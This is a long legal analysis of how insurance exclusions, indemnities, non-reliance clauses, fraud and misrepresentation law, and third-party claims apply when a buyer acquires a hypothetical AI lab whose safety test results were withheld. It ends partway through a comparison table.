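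The insurer may then exclude some losses, and the breadth of the exclusion determines whether it bars the $180 million claim. The narrowest kind applies to a known issue, such as one customer's complaint, and would not bar the claim. A broader one might exclude all losses from the development, use, governance or performance of the target's AI systems, which would bar it. Fasken also describes "absolute" exclusions, which remove anything connected with AI, including misrepresentations about it. A buyer of a shoe retailer might accept an absolute exclusion, but almost every contract, lawsuit and dollar of revenue at an AI lab has some connection with AI, so the lab's buyer would be paying a premium for very little coverage.

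Fasken warns that loose definitions of AI also cause trouble in insurance, so the buyer should ask the insurer to use the same definitions as the sale contract. If the contract refers to "Model 4.2" and the policy to "AI systems", the definitions will not match when the buyer makes a claim.

It is unclear how often insurers impose the broad exclusions. Fasken writes that they "may push for" such terms when the record of the buyer's checks is incomplete. Walter (2026), in *Insurance Gaps Mean Tech Acquisitions Can Inherit AI Liabilities*, states that underwriters are already doing so, but cites Fasken's more cautious article as the source. Reed Smith gives a much milder forecast, telling buyers to expect exclusions for known issues and some regulatory exposures. None of the three gives figures.

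Under a known-issue exclusion, the insurer won't cover a fault that the buyer finds when testing the model. Thorough testing still seems clearly better, because the exclusion is narrow and the buyer can ask the sellers to fix the fault or cover it with a special indemnity. If the buyer barely tests, the insurer may exclude AI altogether.

### An exclusion that leaves the insurance statement true

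The lab also has its own insurance, including a general liability policy that pays when its business injures someone or damages property. In most acquisitions the sellers state that the target's policies are in force, that it has paid the premiums and that no insurer has given notice of cancellation. Walter points out that these statements can all be true of a policy that no longer covers AI.

The Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms many American insurers use, has issued three endorsements (additions that change a standard policy) on generative AI, all dated January 2026:

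- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury part, which includes claims such as defamation.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that American regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed. Approval lets an insurer use a form but doesn't show how many policies now contain it. According to the paper, the forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content such as text, images or code, a definition that includes language models.

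Suppose the example lab and its buyer sign on December 1, 2026. On January 1 the lab's general liability policy renews with CG 40 47 attached, and the sale closes on January 31. In March a technician follows the model's advice about a chemical process, suffers serious burns and sues the lab for $30 million. The general liability insurer refuses to pay. The sellers' statement was true at both signing and closing, so they owe nothing under the general indemnity. The buyer's deal insurance covers only false statements, so it does not pay either, even if it has no AI exclusion. The lab must pay, and the buyer bears the loss as its owner.

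The lab may not have broken a covenant by renewing its insurance. Contracts commonly forbid a target from materially changing its insurance before closing, but Walter notes that such a clause may not stop the target from accepting the renewal its insurer offers. The buyer might not notice the change, because certificates of insurance list the amounts and types of cover but not the endorsements. The law firm Fenwick adds that some insurers narrow cover by revising the basic form, so a search for the word "exclusion" could also miss the change.

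A better statement would describe what the policies cover:

> Schedule 3.20 contains a complete copy of every insurance policy of the Company, with all endorsements and the latest application. Except as listed there, no policy excludes or limits cover for loss arising from artificial intelligence. The Company shall give the Buyer ten business days' notice before accepting a renewal that adds such an exclusion.

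If no insurer will cover the lab without an exclusion, the lab lists the exclusion, and the buyer at least knows about the risk while it can still change the price.

The buyer should keep the lab's old insurance policies. General liability policies usually cover injuries that happen while they are in force, so a 2025 policy with no AI exclusion might pay for an injury that year even if the victim sues in 2027. If the insurer later added an exclusion, that may help the buyer, because courts sometimes treat the change as a sign that the earlier wording was broader. "Tail" cover, however, which extends an existing policy to claims made after closing, keeps that policy's exclusions.

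Policies for directors and officers have a related gap. The insurer W.R. Berkley has introduced an exclusion for claims arising from "statements, disclosures or representations concerning AI", according to the insurance-law blog Policyholder Pulse. If the buyer sued the lab's directors personally over a false safety statement, an insurer using that wording could refuse to pay, and the directors might have little money of their own.

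### Insurance for a measured promise

Some insurers now sell cover for AI, and one type fits the failure-rate specification that the example lab considered earlier. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that its aiSure product lets an AI company guarantee how well its model performs and compensates customers if the model falls short. Munich Re first insured such a model, a fraud detector, in 2018.

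In 2026 the insurer Mosaic, in partnership with aiSure, began offering up to €15 million of cover. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives examples of promises the cover might back: that a valuation model will land within 10% of the final sale price, or that a fraud detector will catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Before offering cover, the insurer studies past predictions and outcomes to see whether the promise is realistic. The policy states the threshold, both sides compare the model's predictions with what happened, and the insurer pays for the resulting losses if the model misses the target.

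Armilla, an agency that writes policies for insurers at Lloyd's of London, describes something similar in *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*. In one example, an AI purchasing agent falls below the order accuracy score listed in the policy and sends clients' orders to the wrong suppliers, and the policy covers the clients' claims for their extra costs. Armilla offers up to $25 million in total per customer and $5 million per model.

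The example lab might insure its promise of a 99.8% refusal rate. If the lab has about a 3% chance of missing the target through bad luck, a $5 million payout would cost the insurer about $150,000 on average. To set the premium, Trout and colleagues suggest adjusting this expected loss for the type of system and for losses that could hit many customers at once, then dividing by one minus the insurer's profit margin. With a 25% margin and no adjustments, the premium would be $200,000.

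The insurer would find this promise harder to check than fraud detection, because a bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, while the lab may never learn which users got help with a weapon. An outside tester's score would have to trigger the payout, and the contract would need to set the amount, perhaps as the cost of retraining. Even then, the largest payout Armilla offers for one model would cover less than 3% of a $180 million loss.

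A buyer should assume that these products don't cover severe misuse unless the policy expressly includes it. Armilla's *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) excluded adversarial attacks, war and terrorist activity, and limited payment to the model's annual cost. Armilla has since widened its cover a great deal. Its current list includes model errors, agents' mistakes and damage to other people's property, but mentions neither deliberate misuse nor bodily injury. However, Armilla (2026) announced that its policy now extends to traditional general liability coverages, which normally include bodily injury, so a buyer would have to check the policy itself to see what is covered.

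Munich Re counts bodily injury among the losses that AI errors can cause, and it sells cover for both lawsuits and broken guarantees. But Munich Re's *aiSure* describes the product as suited to frequent, small losses from errors in daily business use, in contrast to catastrophe insurance. Such errors are very different from a terrorist jailbreaking a model.

A lab with two insurance policies may still be uncovered if someone gets past its model's safeguards using only clever wording. In a joint product from Armilla and the insurer Chaucer, Armilla covers losses from a model's behaviour where no "cyber event" has occurred, while Chaucer covers breaches and outages. The attack does not clearly cause either kind of loss, so a lab buying both should ask the insurers to agree in advance which of them would pay.

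### Losses larger than anyone can pay

An indemnity is worth the smallest of the loss, the cap and the money the payer has left. For the $180 million loss, an uncapped indemnity from shareholders with only $40 million between them is worth less than the $60 million escrow in scenario C.

For a catastrophe, the payer's wealth is the only limit that matters. Suppose sellers who received $1 billion give an uncapped indemnity, and somebody then uses the model to cause $50 billion of harm. Returning all of the sellers' money would cover 2% of the harm, and the buyer's $100 million policy would cover another 0.2%. OpenAI's unlimited indemnity to CoreWeave likewise can't be worth more than the assets OpenAI has left after its other creditors' claims.

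A buyer may need far less than $50 billion. Company law normally limits a parent's loss to what it has invested in a subsidiary, so a buyer that kept the lab separate might lose little more than the $1 billion it paid. That protection is much weaker if the buyer has put the model into its own products, because victims can then sue the buyer directly.

Large developers cannot rely on insurance to cover this liability. OpenAI has secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to sources in the news report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, though another source put the figure much lower. An executive at Aon, the broker that helped OpenAI, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for model providers. Insurers particularly fear a single mistake causing losses for many customers at once, and Trout and colleagues note that three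 model providers account for over 80% of the business market.

The harm addressed by the example lab's original claim is the hardest to insure. As a reference point for biological terrorism, Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion of health-related losses in the United States alone. Ten trillion dollars is 10,000 times the price of the example lab.

No developer can pay for a large enough catastrophe, which affects how developers behave as well as who gets compensated. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that a company that can't pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, because its own losses stop at bankruptcy. Raising an indemnity above what the company owns therefore doesn't help. Trout prefers a narrow legal duty to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that the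 developers would own together. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in more AI insurance, but the argument about bankruptcy doesn't depend on that.

The Price-Anderson Act already applies this arrangement to American nuclear power. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government pays the rest. Under the same scheme, a $50 billion AI disaster would cost the government about $36.5 billion.

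Such a scheme would pay the victims but would not refund a buyer that had overpaid for the lab, so the buyer would still need its escrow and deal insurance. The scheme might, however, give the buyer useful new information. Nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports. If a developers' mutual did the same, the example lab could show its buyer the inspection report and the premium, and warrant that both were genuine.

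## Reliance, disclaimers and fraud

Nearly every cap on sellers' liability has an exception for fraud. A buyer with a $180 million loss and a $5 million cap will therefore look hard for lies, and the buyer in the example lab's sale might find several.

Suppose the lab ran two more tests of Model 4.2 before the sale and left them out of Annex B. In the worse one, the model complied with 140 of 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons. The engineer who ran it told the founder, who is the chief executive and owns 40% of the lab. Before signing, the buyer nevertheless received four reassuring statements:

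- The contract stated that Annex B listed every test of how Model 4.2 responds to such requests.
- A model report on the lab's website stated that the model had refused every such request in testing.
- A slide in the sales presentation read "We believe Model 4.2 is safe" and "Our safety work leads the industry".
- On a call, the buyer's expert asked whether the model had ever done badly on a test of this kind, and the engineer said no.

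### Statements outside the contract

To prove fraud in Delaware, a buyer must show that the seller knowingly made a false statement to influence it, and that it justifiably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. In *Paragon Metals Holdings LLC v. Smith* (2026), a seller argued that an accusation this serious needs stronger proof than an ordinary civil claim. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, so the buyer only has to show that fraud is more likely than not.

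If the contract did not deal with statements made elsewhere, the engineer's answer would probably give the buyer its best claim outside the contract, because the engineer was describing a past event and knew the answer was false. The sentence in the model report would support a claim nearly as strong. Because the buyer now owns the lab, it would still have to connect these lies to the former shareholders. The obvious link is the founder, who knew about the bad test and approved the report.

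Sellers use two clauses to limit such claims. An entire-agreement clause, which American lawyers also call an integration clause, provides that the written contract is the whole deal. It stops the engineer's answer from becoming a contractual promise, but it does not stop the buyer from suing for fraud. That takes a non-reliance clause, in which the buyer states that it relied on nothing outside the written contract:

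> The Buyer has not relied on any statement about the Company or its models, except those in Article 3 of this Agreement, and will not bring a claim based on any other statement.

An entire-agreement clause can also hurt the sellers. Dura Medic's sellers argued that they had told the buyers about the missing Medicare audits on a call. The court found that they had not, and added that a disclosure on a call would not have changed the written statement, according to Favia, Dhanawade and Stanger (2025), in *Chancery Court Clarifies Delaware’s Stance on Sandbagging and Transaction Multiple for Damages*. So if the engineer had disclosed the bad test on the call but the lab had left it out of Annex B, the buyer could still have sued on the annex.

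The leading decision on non-reliance clauses is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Abry Partners V, L.P. v. F & W Acquisition LLC* (2006). Its reasoning is that a sophisticated buyer who signs such a clause and later swears that it relied on a slide must have been untruthful on one of the two occasions. The court would not let a buyer give that assurance to get a deal and then contradict it in order to sue. With the clause in the contract, Delaware law leaves the example lab's buyer with this:

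| Statement | Without a non-reliance clause | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Warranty claim, and a fraud claim if the sellers knew it was false | The same |
| Model report | Fraud claim if the sellers knew | No claim |
| Slide | Probably no claim | No claim |
| Engineer's answer | Fraud claim if the buyer can tie it to the sellers | No claim |

The rule lets an engineer lie on a call without consequences for the sellers, which may seem wrong. The best argument for it is that sellers cannot supervise everything hundreds of employees say during a sale, and a buyer who cares about an answer can ask for it in the contract. That argument is weaker for safety than for most subjects, because a buyer learns a lot about a model by talking to the people who tested it and may not know in advance which answer will matter.

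The buyer can deal with this by writing the outside statements into the contract. It could keep a log of its questions and the lab's answers, attach the log as an annex, and have the lab warrant that the answers are accurate. It could ask for the same warranty for the model report. The lab's lawyers would probably want to remove careless answers first, and the buyer could learn from which ones they removed.

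Other laws protect the buyer slightly more. New York's highest court enforced a specific disclaimer of reliance in *Danann Realty v. Harris* (1959), but New York courts make an exception for facts peculiarly within the other side's knowledge. Unpublished test results seem to fit that exception, although courts are less willing to apply it to experienced buyers who could have insisted on a warranty. Federal securities law also applies to share purchases, and it voids agreements to waive its protections. In *AES v. Dow Chemical* (2003), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that a non-reliance clause did not automatically defeat a securities fraud claim, though it made reasonable reliance harder to prove. The federal appeals court in New York had enforced a similar clause in *Harsco v. Segui* (1996).

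### When the buyer makes the false statement

Sellers can be deceived too, particularly when part of the price depends on what happens after closing. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion plus up to $2.35 billion if the robots met certain milestones. Its chief executive told Auris that one $100 million payment was "high[ly] certain". Johnson & Johnson's deal team knew but did not tell Auris that a patient in the relevant study had recently died and that the American regulator had opened an investigation.

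Johnson & Johnson had signed a non-reliance clause, but Auris had not. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Extracontractual Fraud Claim in Earnout Dispute* explains that a disclaimer binds only the party that made it. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the fraud finding in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, even though a clause limited the parties to their contractual remedies. The trial court had set the fraud damages at about $61 million, its estimate of what the payment was realistically worth when the chief executive spoke.

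A trial decision that July followed the same approach. The owners of a debt-collection platform were buying SwervePay, a payments company, and part of the price depended on how many of the platform's payments SwervePay could take over. They told SwervePay's sellers that the platform handled $34 billion of payments, although their own analyst had put the true figure at about $5.2 billion. Their emails discussed whether there was any "intellectually honest way" to present the higher figure. According to *No Swerving from Fraud* (Grosack, 2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery awarded the sellers about $75.7 million plus interest. The buyers argued that the sellers should have asked for a warranty of the figure, but the court held that without a clear non-reliance clause, silence in the contract favours the party alleging fraud.

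An AI lab's sellers could easily be in a similar position. Suppose $200 million of the price for the example lab depends on the release of its next model by the end of 2027. The buyer tells the founder, "Our safety committee has already approved the release plan," and "We will give your team all the chips it needs." If the committee has never met, the first statement is false and the founder may have a fraud claim. The second is a promise about the future, which Grosack notes generally can't support a fraud claim, so the founder should have the chip supply written into the contract as a covenant.

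That distinction may matter in a suit by the founders of the technology company Constellation Network. According to Law360's *AI Firm's $170M Merger Built On False Promises, Suit Says*, they accuse AIAI Holdings, an AI holding company, and its chairman of fraudulently enticing them into a $170 million merger and then withholding promised funding. The case was newly filed as of November 2026, and the allegations concern money, not technical claims or safety. A promise to provide funding is about the future, so the founders will probably have to show that AIAI never intended to keep it or misstated what it already had.

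Buyers' lawyers now have a strong reason to make non-reliance clauses mutual, and Grosack offers sample wording. The founder should resist signing one until the important assurances are in the contract.

### Lies inside the contract

The example lab's buyer signed the non-reliance clause, so it can base a claim only on the false statement about Annex B. Its warranty claim is capped at $5 million, and whether it can recover more also depends on ABRY.

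ABRY Partners, a private equity firm, agreed to buy a publishing company for $500 million under a contract that limited its remedy for false statements to $20 million. ABRY alleged that the seller had knowingly helped to inflate the company's accounts, and it wanted to undo the purchase. Delaware law values both the freedom to agree on such limits and the refusal to protect fraud, and the court had to choose between them. It held that a seller cannot limit its liability for lies it deliberately told in the contract, or for the company's statements in it if the seller knew they were false. The limit still applies if the seller was only careless or reckless.

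In *Express Scripts, Inc. v. Bracket Holdings Corp.* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court threw out an $82.1 million jury verdict because the trial judge had told the jury that recklessness was enough, while the contract required "deliberate" fraud. The buyer had paid $187 million for three pharmaceutical research businesses and agreed that, except for deliberate fraud and breaches of a few basic representations, it could recover only from its deal insurance. It collected $13 million from the insurer, then sued the sellers for inflating revenue. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial.

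McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Rules on Contractual Limitation on Liability Provision* noted that the court had discussed ABRY approvingly without expressly adopting it. Five years later, in the Johnson & Johnson case, the court applied ABRY's approach to non-reliance clauses, so a seller would be unwise to count on a different result.

Recklessness is probably the commoner fault at an AI lab. Consider three versions of how the two tests came to be missing from Annex B:

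1. The founder knew about them and told staff to leave them out. That is deliberate, and no cap protects the founder.
2. The founder had heard that "some runs looked bad", never asked which ones, and signed. That may be reckless. Under a contract like Express Scripts', the cap would hold.
3. A junior employee built the annex from a folder that did not contain the two tests, and nobody noticed. That is at most careless, and the cap holds.

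A buyer who wants to recover in the second version should define "Fraud" in the contract to include recklessness, though sellers commonly ask to exclude it.

The buyer also needs to know which sellers lied. Suppose the founder received $400 million of the $1 billion price, a venture fund $350 million, and employees the rest. Under the reasoning in ABRY, the founder owes the whole $180 million in the first version, while a fund that knew nothing keeps the cap on its liability. If only the head of safety had known, and had received $10 million, the buyer would have a good fraud claim against someone whose share of the price would cover only about 6% of the loss. Some contracts avoid this by lifting the cap for every seller if the company committed fraud. Investment funds dislike that because they distribute their share of the price to their own investors and do not want to ask for it back.

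Proof of what people knew may be easier to find at a lab than at most companies, because a lab usually has dated test logs, chat messages about the results, and a record of who opened the results file. SwervePay's sellers won largely because of the other side's internal emails.

### Ignored warning signs

Sellers often reply that the buyer should have found the problem itself. The $100 million sale of Paragon Metals, a car-parts maker, is a good test of this argument. The company's founder, Michael Smith, warranted that he knew of no major customer planning to buy less. But he had received a letter from one of his largest customers about reduced orders. The customer had drafted a contract amendment with the lower volumes, and Smith got the customer to remove the figures in return for a $300,000 rebate, which he paid through an overseas affiliate.

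The buyer spent $1 million on its investigation but missed several warnings. One draft document mentioned the letter in crossed-out text. The buyer asked about it, accepted Smith's false explanation and never requested the letter. A later email from Smith referred to the cancellation, but the buyer did not read it. The trial court held that the buyer had been wilfully blind and could not claim to have relied on the warranty.

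In July 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision. Wilful blindness requires a person to think something is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The court called the buyer "perhaps naïve". The contract also stated that the buyer had investigated "to its satisfaction", which the court did not read as a duty to investigate well. The court sent the case back to the trial court to assess damages.

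This helps buyers of AI labs, because they cannot read everything. Suppose a lab's data room contained 400,000 test transcripts, including a few dozen from the missing test. Under *Paragon Metals*, a buyer that never opened them could still sue for fraud. A buyer whose expert saw "Feb. run, 14%" in a footnote, asked about it and received a false answer could probably sue too. The buyer's claim would be in jeopardy if the expert had suspected the truth and the deal team had then told the expert to stop looking.

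### A buyer whose own tests found the flaw

A buyer that actually knows a statement is false, as opposed to one that missed a warning, has no fraud claim because the statement did not deceive it. Whether it can still sue for breach of warranty depends on the law that governs the contract. Lawyers call such a warranty claim "sandbagging" if the buyer knew the statement was false when it signed or closed.

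New York's rule comes from its Court of Appeals' decision in *CBS v. Ziff-Davis Publ. Co* (1990). CBS agreed to pay $362.5 million for 12 magazines, and the seller warranted their accounts. Before closing, CBS's accountants concluded that the accounts were wrong. The seller denied this and threatened to sue if CBS did not close. Both sides agreed that closing would not waive anyone's rights, and CBS closed and then sued. The court held that CBS did not need to have believed the accounts, only that it was buying the seller's promise about them. The dissenting judge thought that CBS "wanted to have its cake and eat it, too" by closing when it could have walked away and then suing.

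The federal appeals court in New York later narrowed the rule. In *Galli v. Metz* (1992), it held that if the seller discloses the facts that make a warranty false, and the buyer closes with full knowledge and acceptance of them, the buyer loses its claim unless it expressly preserves its rights. If the buyer learned the truth from someone else, it may still sue. The court applied this distinction in *Rogath v. Siebenmann* (1997), a dispute over a painting sold as the work of Francis Bacon, and sent the case back because it was unclear what the seller had told the buyer.

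Delaware's trial courts are friendlier to buyers. In *Dura Medic*, the Court of Chancery followed *Akorn* and held that a buyer can sue on a warranty whatever it knew beforehand. Favia and colleagues write that earlier decisions had not squarely decided this for claims for money after closing. The court did not strictly need to decide it in *Dura Medic* either, because it found that the sellers had not told the buyers about the audits. *Sandbagging the Unsophisticated Seller* (2024) recounts that the Delaware Supreme Court said in 2018 that it had "not yet resolved this interesting question". *Paragon Metals* did not settle the matter either, because it was about fraud. The law firm Morris James therefore advises parties to write the rule they want into the contract. Fasken reports that most American and Canadian deals do not address the issue, while 10% expressly let the buyer claim despite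 its knowledge. The share is 22.5% for venture-backed and high-growth technology companies.

Suppose the example lab warrants that Model 4.2 refuses at least 99.8% of a defined set of dangerous requests. Before closing, the buyer's own testers find that it refuses 86%, and the buyer closes anyway. The buyer would probably keep its warranty claim in Delaware. It probably would in New York too, because it learned the truth from its own testing. But if the lab had run the test on its own computers and sent over the results, the sellers would argue that they were the source of the buyer's knowledge. The buyer should do what CBS did and get a signed letter before closing that preserves its rights.

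Keeping the warranty claim may not be worth much, however. Deal insurance excludes breaches that the buyer knew about, and the buyer normally has to sign a declaration that it knows of none. Assume the same $180 million loss, a $100 million policy that covers AI with a $5 million retention, a $5 million cap, and a founder who lied in the contract and can pay:

| What the buyer knew at closing | Insurer pays | Sellers pay | Buyer bears |
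|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | $80 million | Nothing |
| That the warranty was false | Nothing | $5 million | $175 million |

In the first row, the insurer may try to recover its $100 million from the founder, since policies like the one in Express Scripts preserve that right for deliberate fraud. In the second row, a buyer would not get even the $5 million if its contract let the sellers' statements expire at closing, as SpaceX's contract with Cursor did.

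Testing is still worthwhile if the buyer acts on the result before closing. The Court of Chancery has twice let a buyer terminate over a false statement it had known about earlier, most recently in a case the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2024. A buyer that finds a problem and closes anyway may be unable to recover its losses later.

The buyer should also identify which statement its tests disproved. If the testers find that the model helps with weapons, the buyer knows that a warranty of good performance is false, but not that Annex B is incomplete, because the lab might never have noticed the fault. The buyer could therefore still sue for fraud over the annex, but its loss would be hard to prove because it bought the lab knowing that the model was unsafe.

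Software complicates the question of what a buyer knew, as it does for sellers. If the buyer's AI review tool marks a transcript as a failure and nobody reads the result, *Paragon Metals* suggests that the buyer did not actually know of the failure. An insurer may take a different view, and Fasken warns that the policy and the sale contract may define knowledge differently. The buyer could ask for matching definitions that cover only what named members of its deal team had read.

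### "We believe the model is safe"

A statement must be specific enough to be true or false before anyone can sue on it. Courts call vague boasting "puffery". Johnson & Johnson had also praised its "skills, experience, and resources" and offered Auris access to its "global candy store" of assets, and the trial court held that such phrases were too aspirational to be fraud. "Our safety work leads the industry" is the same kind of statement. "High[ly] certain" was not puffery, because it gave a level of confidence about a particular event when the company already knew of facts that undermined it. A lab could face a similar fraud claim if it tells a buyer that a catastrophe is "very unlikely" while withholding a failed test.

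"We believe Model 4.2 is safe" is an opinion. The US Supreme Court's main ruling on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had stated in a share prospectus that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued over payments it had received from drug makers, and investors claimed that the prospectus was false. The court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But it identified three ways in which an opinion can still create liability:

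- The speaker does not actually hold it.
- It contains a factual claim that is false. An example adapted to the lab would be "We believe the model is safe because it passed every test."
- The speaker leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume.

The court's example of the last was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice. Readers would expect such a statement to have a proper basis. But the court said a company need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues approved, because readers know that opinions rest on mixed evidence.

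For the example lab, much therefore depends on what happened after the bad test. If the founder knew that the model had complied with 14% of requests and the lab did nothing, the founder either did not believe the slide or left out the most important fact about its basis. If the lab added filters and the filtered model passed a repeat of the same test, the opinion looks fair, even though the slide omitted the first result. The case is hardest if the lab added filters, sincerely thought they worked, and never repeated the test. I think the slide would then be misleading, because a buyer who reads that a developer believes its model is safe will assume the developer checked. If the bad result came from one small test with a scoring error, and forty sound tests went well, that result would be more like the junior lawyer's doubts.

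*Omnicare* interpreted a law about share prospectuses that does not require investors to prove the company meant to deceive them. It does not directly govern the private sale of a lab. Federal appeals courts have used its reasoning in ordinary securities fraud cases, which can include private share sales, but the buyer in those cases must also prove intent or recklessness. The non-reliance clause would be a further obstacle to a claim about a slide.

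The same reasoning is more useful for drafting. Lawyers sometimes settle an argument over a safety warranty by having the lab state only what it believes. "The Company believes that Model 4.2 is safe" gives the buyer very little, because the statement is true if the belief is honest, much as Dura Medic's estimate was. The buyer could accept the opinion and ask for its basis as a fact:

> The Company believes that the Safety Case supports the use of Model 4.2 with the Safeguards. Its safety committee reviewed the results of every test listed in Annex B before the Company formed this belief. The Company knows of no other test result that a reasonable expert would consider inconsistent with that belief.

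If the lab then left out the bad test, the last sentence would be false, and the buyer would not need *Omnicare* at all.

### The same four statements in England

English law gives the buyer a claim that American law mostly lacks. A false statement of fact that induces someone to sign a contract is a misrepresentation, even if the speaker was honest. Under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the other party to the contract owes damages unless it proves that it believed the statement, on reasonable grounds, up to the time of signing. The buyer does not have to prove that anyone knew the statement was false. A founder who sincerely believed the model report, but had never asked for a list of the lab's tests, might well lose. The buyer may also ask the court to undo the contract, though under section 2(2) the court can award damages instead.

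So the engineer's answer and the model report would support strong claims in England if the contract had no disclaimer. If it has one, a court can still use section 3 of the Act to strike down a clause that excludes liability for misrepresentation, unless the clause was reasonable. In *First Tower Trustees v CDS* (2018), the Court of Appeal applied that test to a statement of non-reliance, because a party cannot avoid the Act by rewording an exclusion. Courts often find such clauses reasonable between large companies with good lawyers, but no clause protects a seller from its own fraud.

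The warranty about Annex B raises a separate question, which is whether it is a representation as well. The answer can change the size of the damages. For breach of warranty, the buyer gets the difference between what the lab would be worth if the statement were true and what it is really worth. For misrepresentation, it gets roughly the difference between what it paid and what it received. Assume that the buyer paid $1 billion, the lab is worth $820 million, and no cap applies:

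| Value of the lab if the warranty had been true | Warranty damages | Misrepresentation damages |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 billion (the buyer got a good price) | $280 million | $180 million |
| $900 million (the buyer overpaid) | $80 million | $180 million |

A buyer that overpaid, or that missed the deadline for warranty claims, would much prefer to sue for misrepresentation. The buyer in *Idemitsu Kosan v Sumitomo* (2016) had missed the deadline and tried this, but the High Court rejected the attempt. It held that a seller who signs a contract containing warranties is making promises, not also telling the buyer something beforehand to persuade it to sign. Sending drafts of the warranties during negotiations did not change that. *Sycamore Bidco v Breslin* (2012) had reached a similar result, partly because the contract itself treated warranties and representations as different things. The judge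 in *Invertec v De Mol* (2009) had taken the opposite view, so the wording still matters. An English buyer that wants both remedies should ask the sellers to state expressly that each safety warranty is also a representation, though they will probably refuse.

English law on known breaches is less settled than Delaware's, and contracts usually deal with the point. In *Infiniteland v Artisan Contracting* (2005), the contract preserved the buyer's claims except where its investigation had given it "actual knowledge" of the problem. The Court of Appeal indicated that this did not include what only the buyer's accountants knew. If the example lab's buyer had hired an outside tester who found the flaw but mentioned it only on page 90 of a report, the buyer might keep its claim under similar wording. The seller could prevent this by having the contract count the tester's knowledge as the buyer's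 own.

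## Liability to people outside the contract

Almost every claim discussed so far belongs to someone who signed a contract. People who signed nothing may also rely on the example lab's safety statements or suffer harm from its model.

Suppose the lab keeps a safety file containing the sale contract with Annex B, the model report from its website, and a report by an outside evaluator. The evaluator tested Model 4.2 before the sale and reported that the model refused all 500 dangerous requests. But the evaluator's scoring software had a fault, and the model had complied with 70 of them.

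### A later lender

A year after the sale, a bank reads the file and lends the lab $50 million. The failures become public, customers leave, the lab goes bankrupt and the bank loses $20 million. The bank can claim against the lab under the loan agreement, but the lab has no money. The bank therefore considers suing the evaluator and the former shareholders, who promised the buyer that Annex B was complete.

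The former shareholders promised the bank nothing. The bank could enforce their promise only as a third-party beneficiary, a person who did not sign a contract but may enforce it. American courts ask whether the people who signed meant to give that person a right, and it is not enough that the promise would have helped. Most sale contracts also contain a clause like this:

> This Agreement gives no right or remedy to anyone except the parties and the persons entitled to indemnity under Article 8.

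Courts usually enforce these clauses, so the bank should check whether it falls within the exception. English law is more generous to outsiders by default. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a term meant to benefit it if the contract identifies it by name or description. But the parties can exclude this right, and English sale contracts usually do. The sellers could have agreed to cover "any lender to the Company", but that would have exposed them to an unknown number of claimants for no extra money.

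The buyer could instead assign its own claims to the bank. Lenders that finance acquisitions often take such an assignment as security. The bank's claim is subject to the same cap and deadline as the buyer's, and to anything the buyer did to damage it. If the sellers' cap was $100 million and they have already paid the buyer $85 million, the bank can collect at most $15 million. If the statements expired at closing, as Cursor's did, the bank collects nothing on them.

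Some contracts restrict assignment. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer needs Anthropic's consent to transfer its rights, while Anthropic may transfer its side of the contract when it sells the business. A customer's lender would gain little from an assignment, because Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to enter into the contract and that doing so does not violate its corporate rules, and it supplies the service "as is".

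### What a careless evaluator owes the bank

The evaluator made the mistake but never dealt with the bank. New York's highest court considered a similar problem in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). An accounting firm had certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. The balance sheet put the importer's net worth at about $1 million, but the importer was insolvent. Ultramares, a finance company, lent the importer money and lost it.

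The court refused to hold the accountants liable to Ultramares for carelessness. Judge Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The accountants could still be liable for fraud, which included certifying the figures without genuinely believing them. In *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), the same court said that a lender can sue accountants for carelessness only if they knew the lender would rely on their work for a particular purpose and did something that linked them to the lender.

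Many other states follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under that section, someone who writes a careless report is liable to a limited group of people whom they mean to inform, or know their client will inform, for a particular transaction or a very similar one. They can be liable even if they don't know those people's names. In one of the Restatement's examples, accountants audit a company on the understanding that the report is for one named bank. If that bank fails and the company uses the report to borrow from another, the accountants are not liable to the second bank.

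England reached a similar position in two steps. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency asked about a client's finances, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". The client failed. The House of Lords held that a careless statement can create liability for financial loss without a contract, if the speaker takes on responsibility for it. The bank won because of its disclaimer. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a company relied on audited accounts when it bought shares in an electronics maker and then took it over. The Lords held that the auditors owed it no duty, because their report was meant to help the shareholders as a body supervise the directors, not to guide anyone's investments.

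The evaluator's position therefore depends mostly on what it knew when it reported:

| What the evaluator knew | New York | States that follow section 552 | England |
|---|---|---|---|
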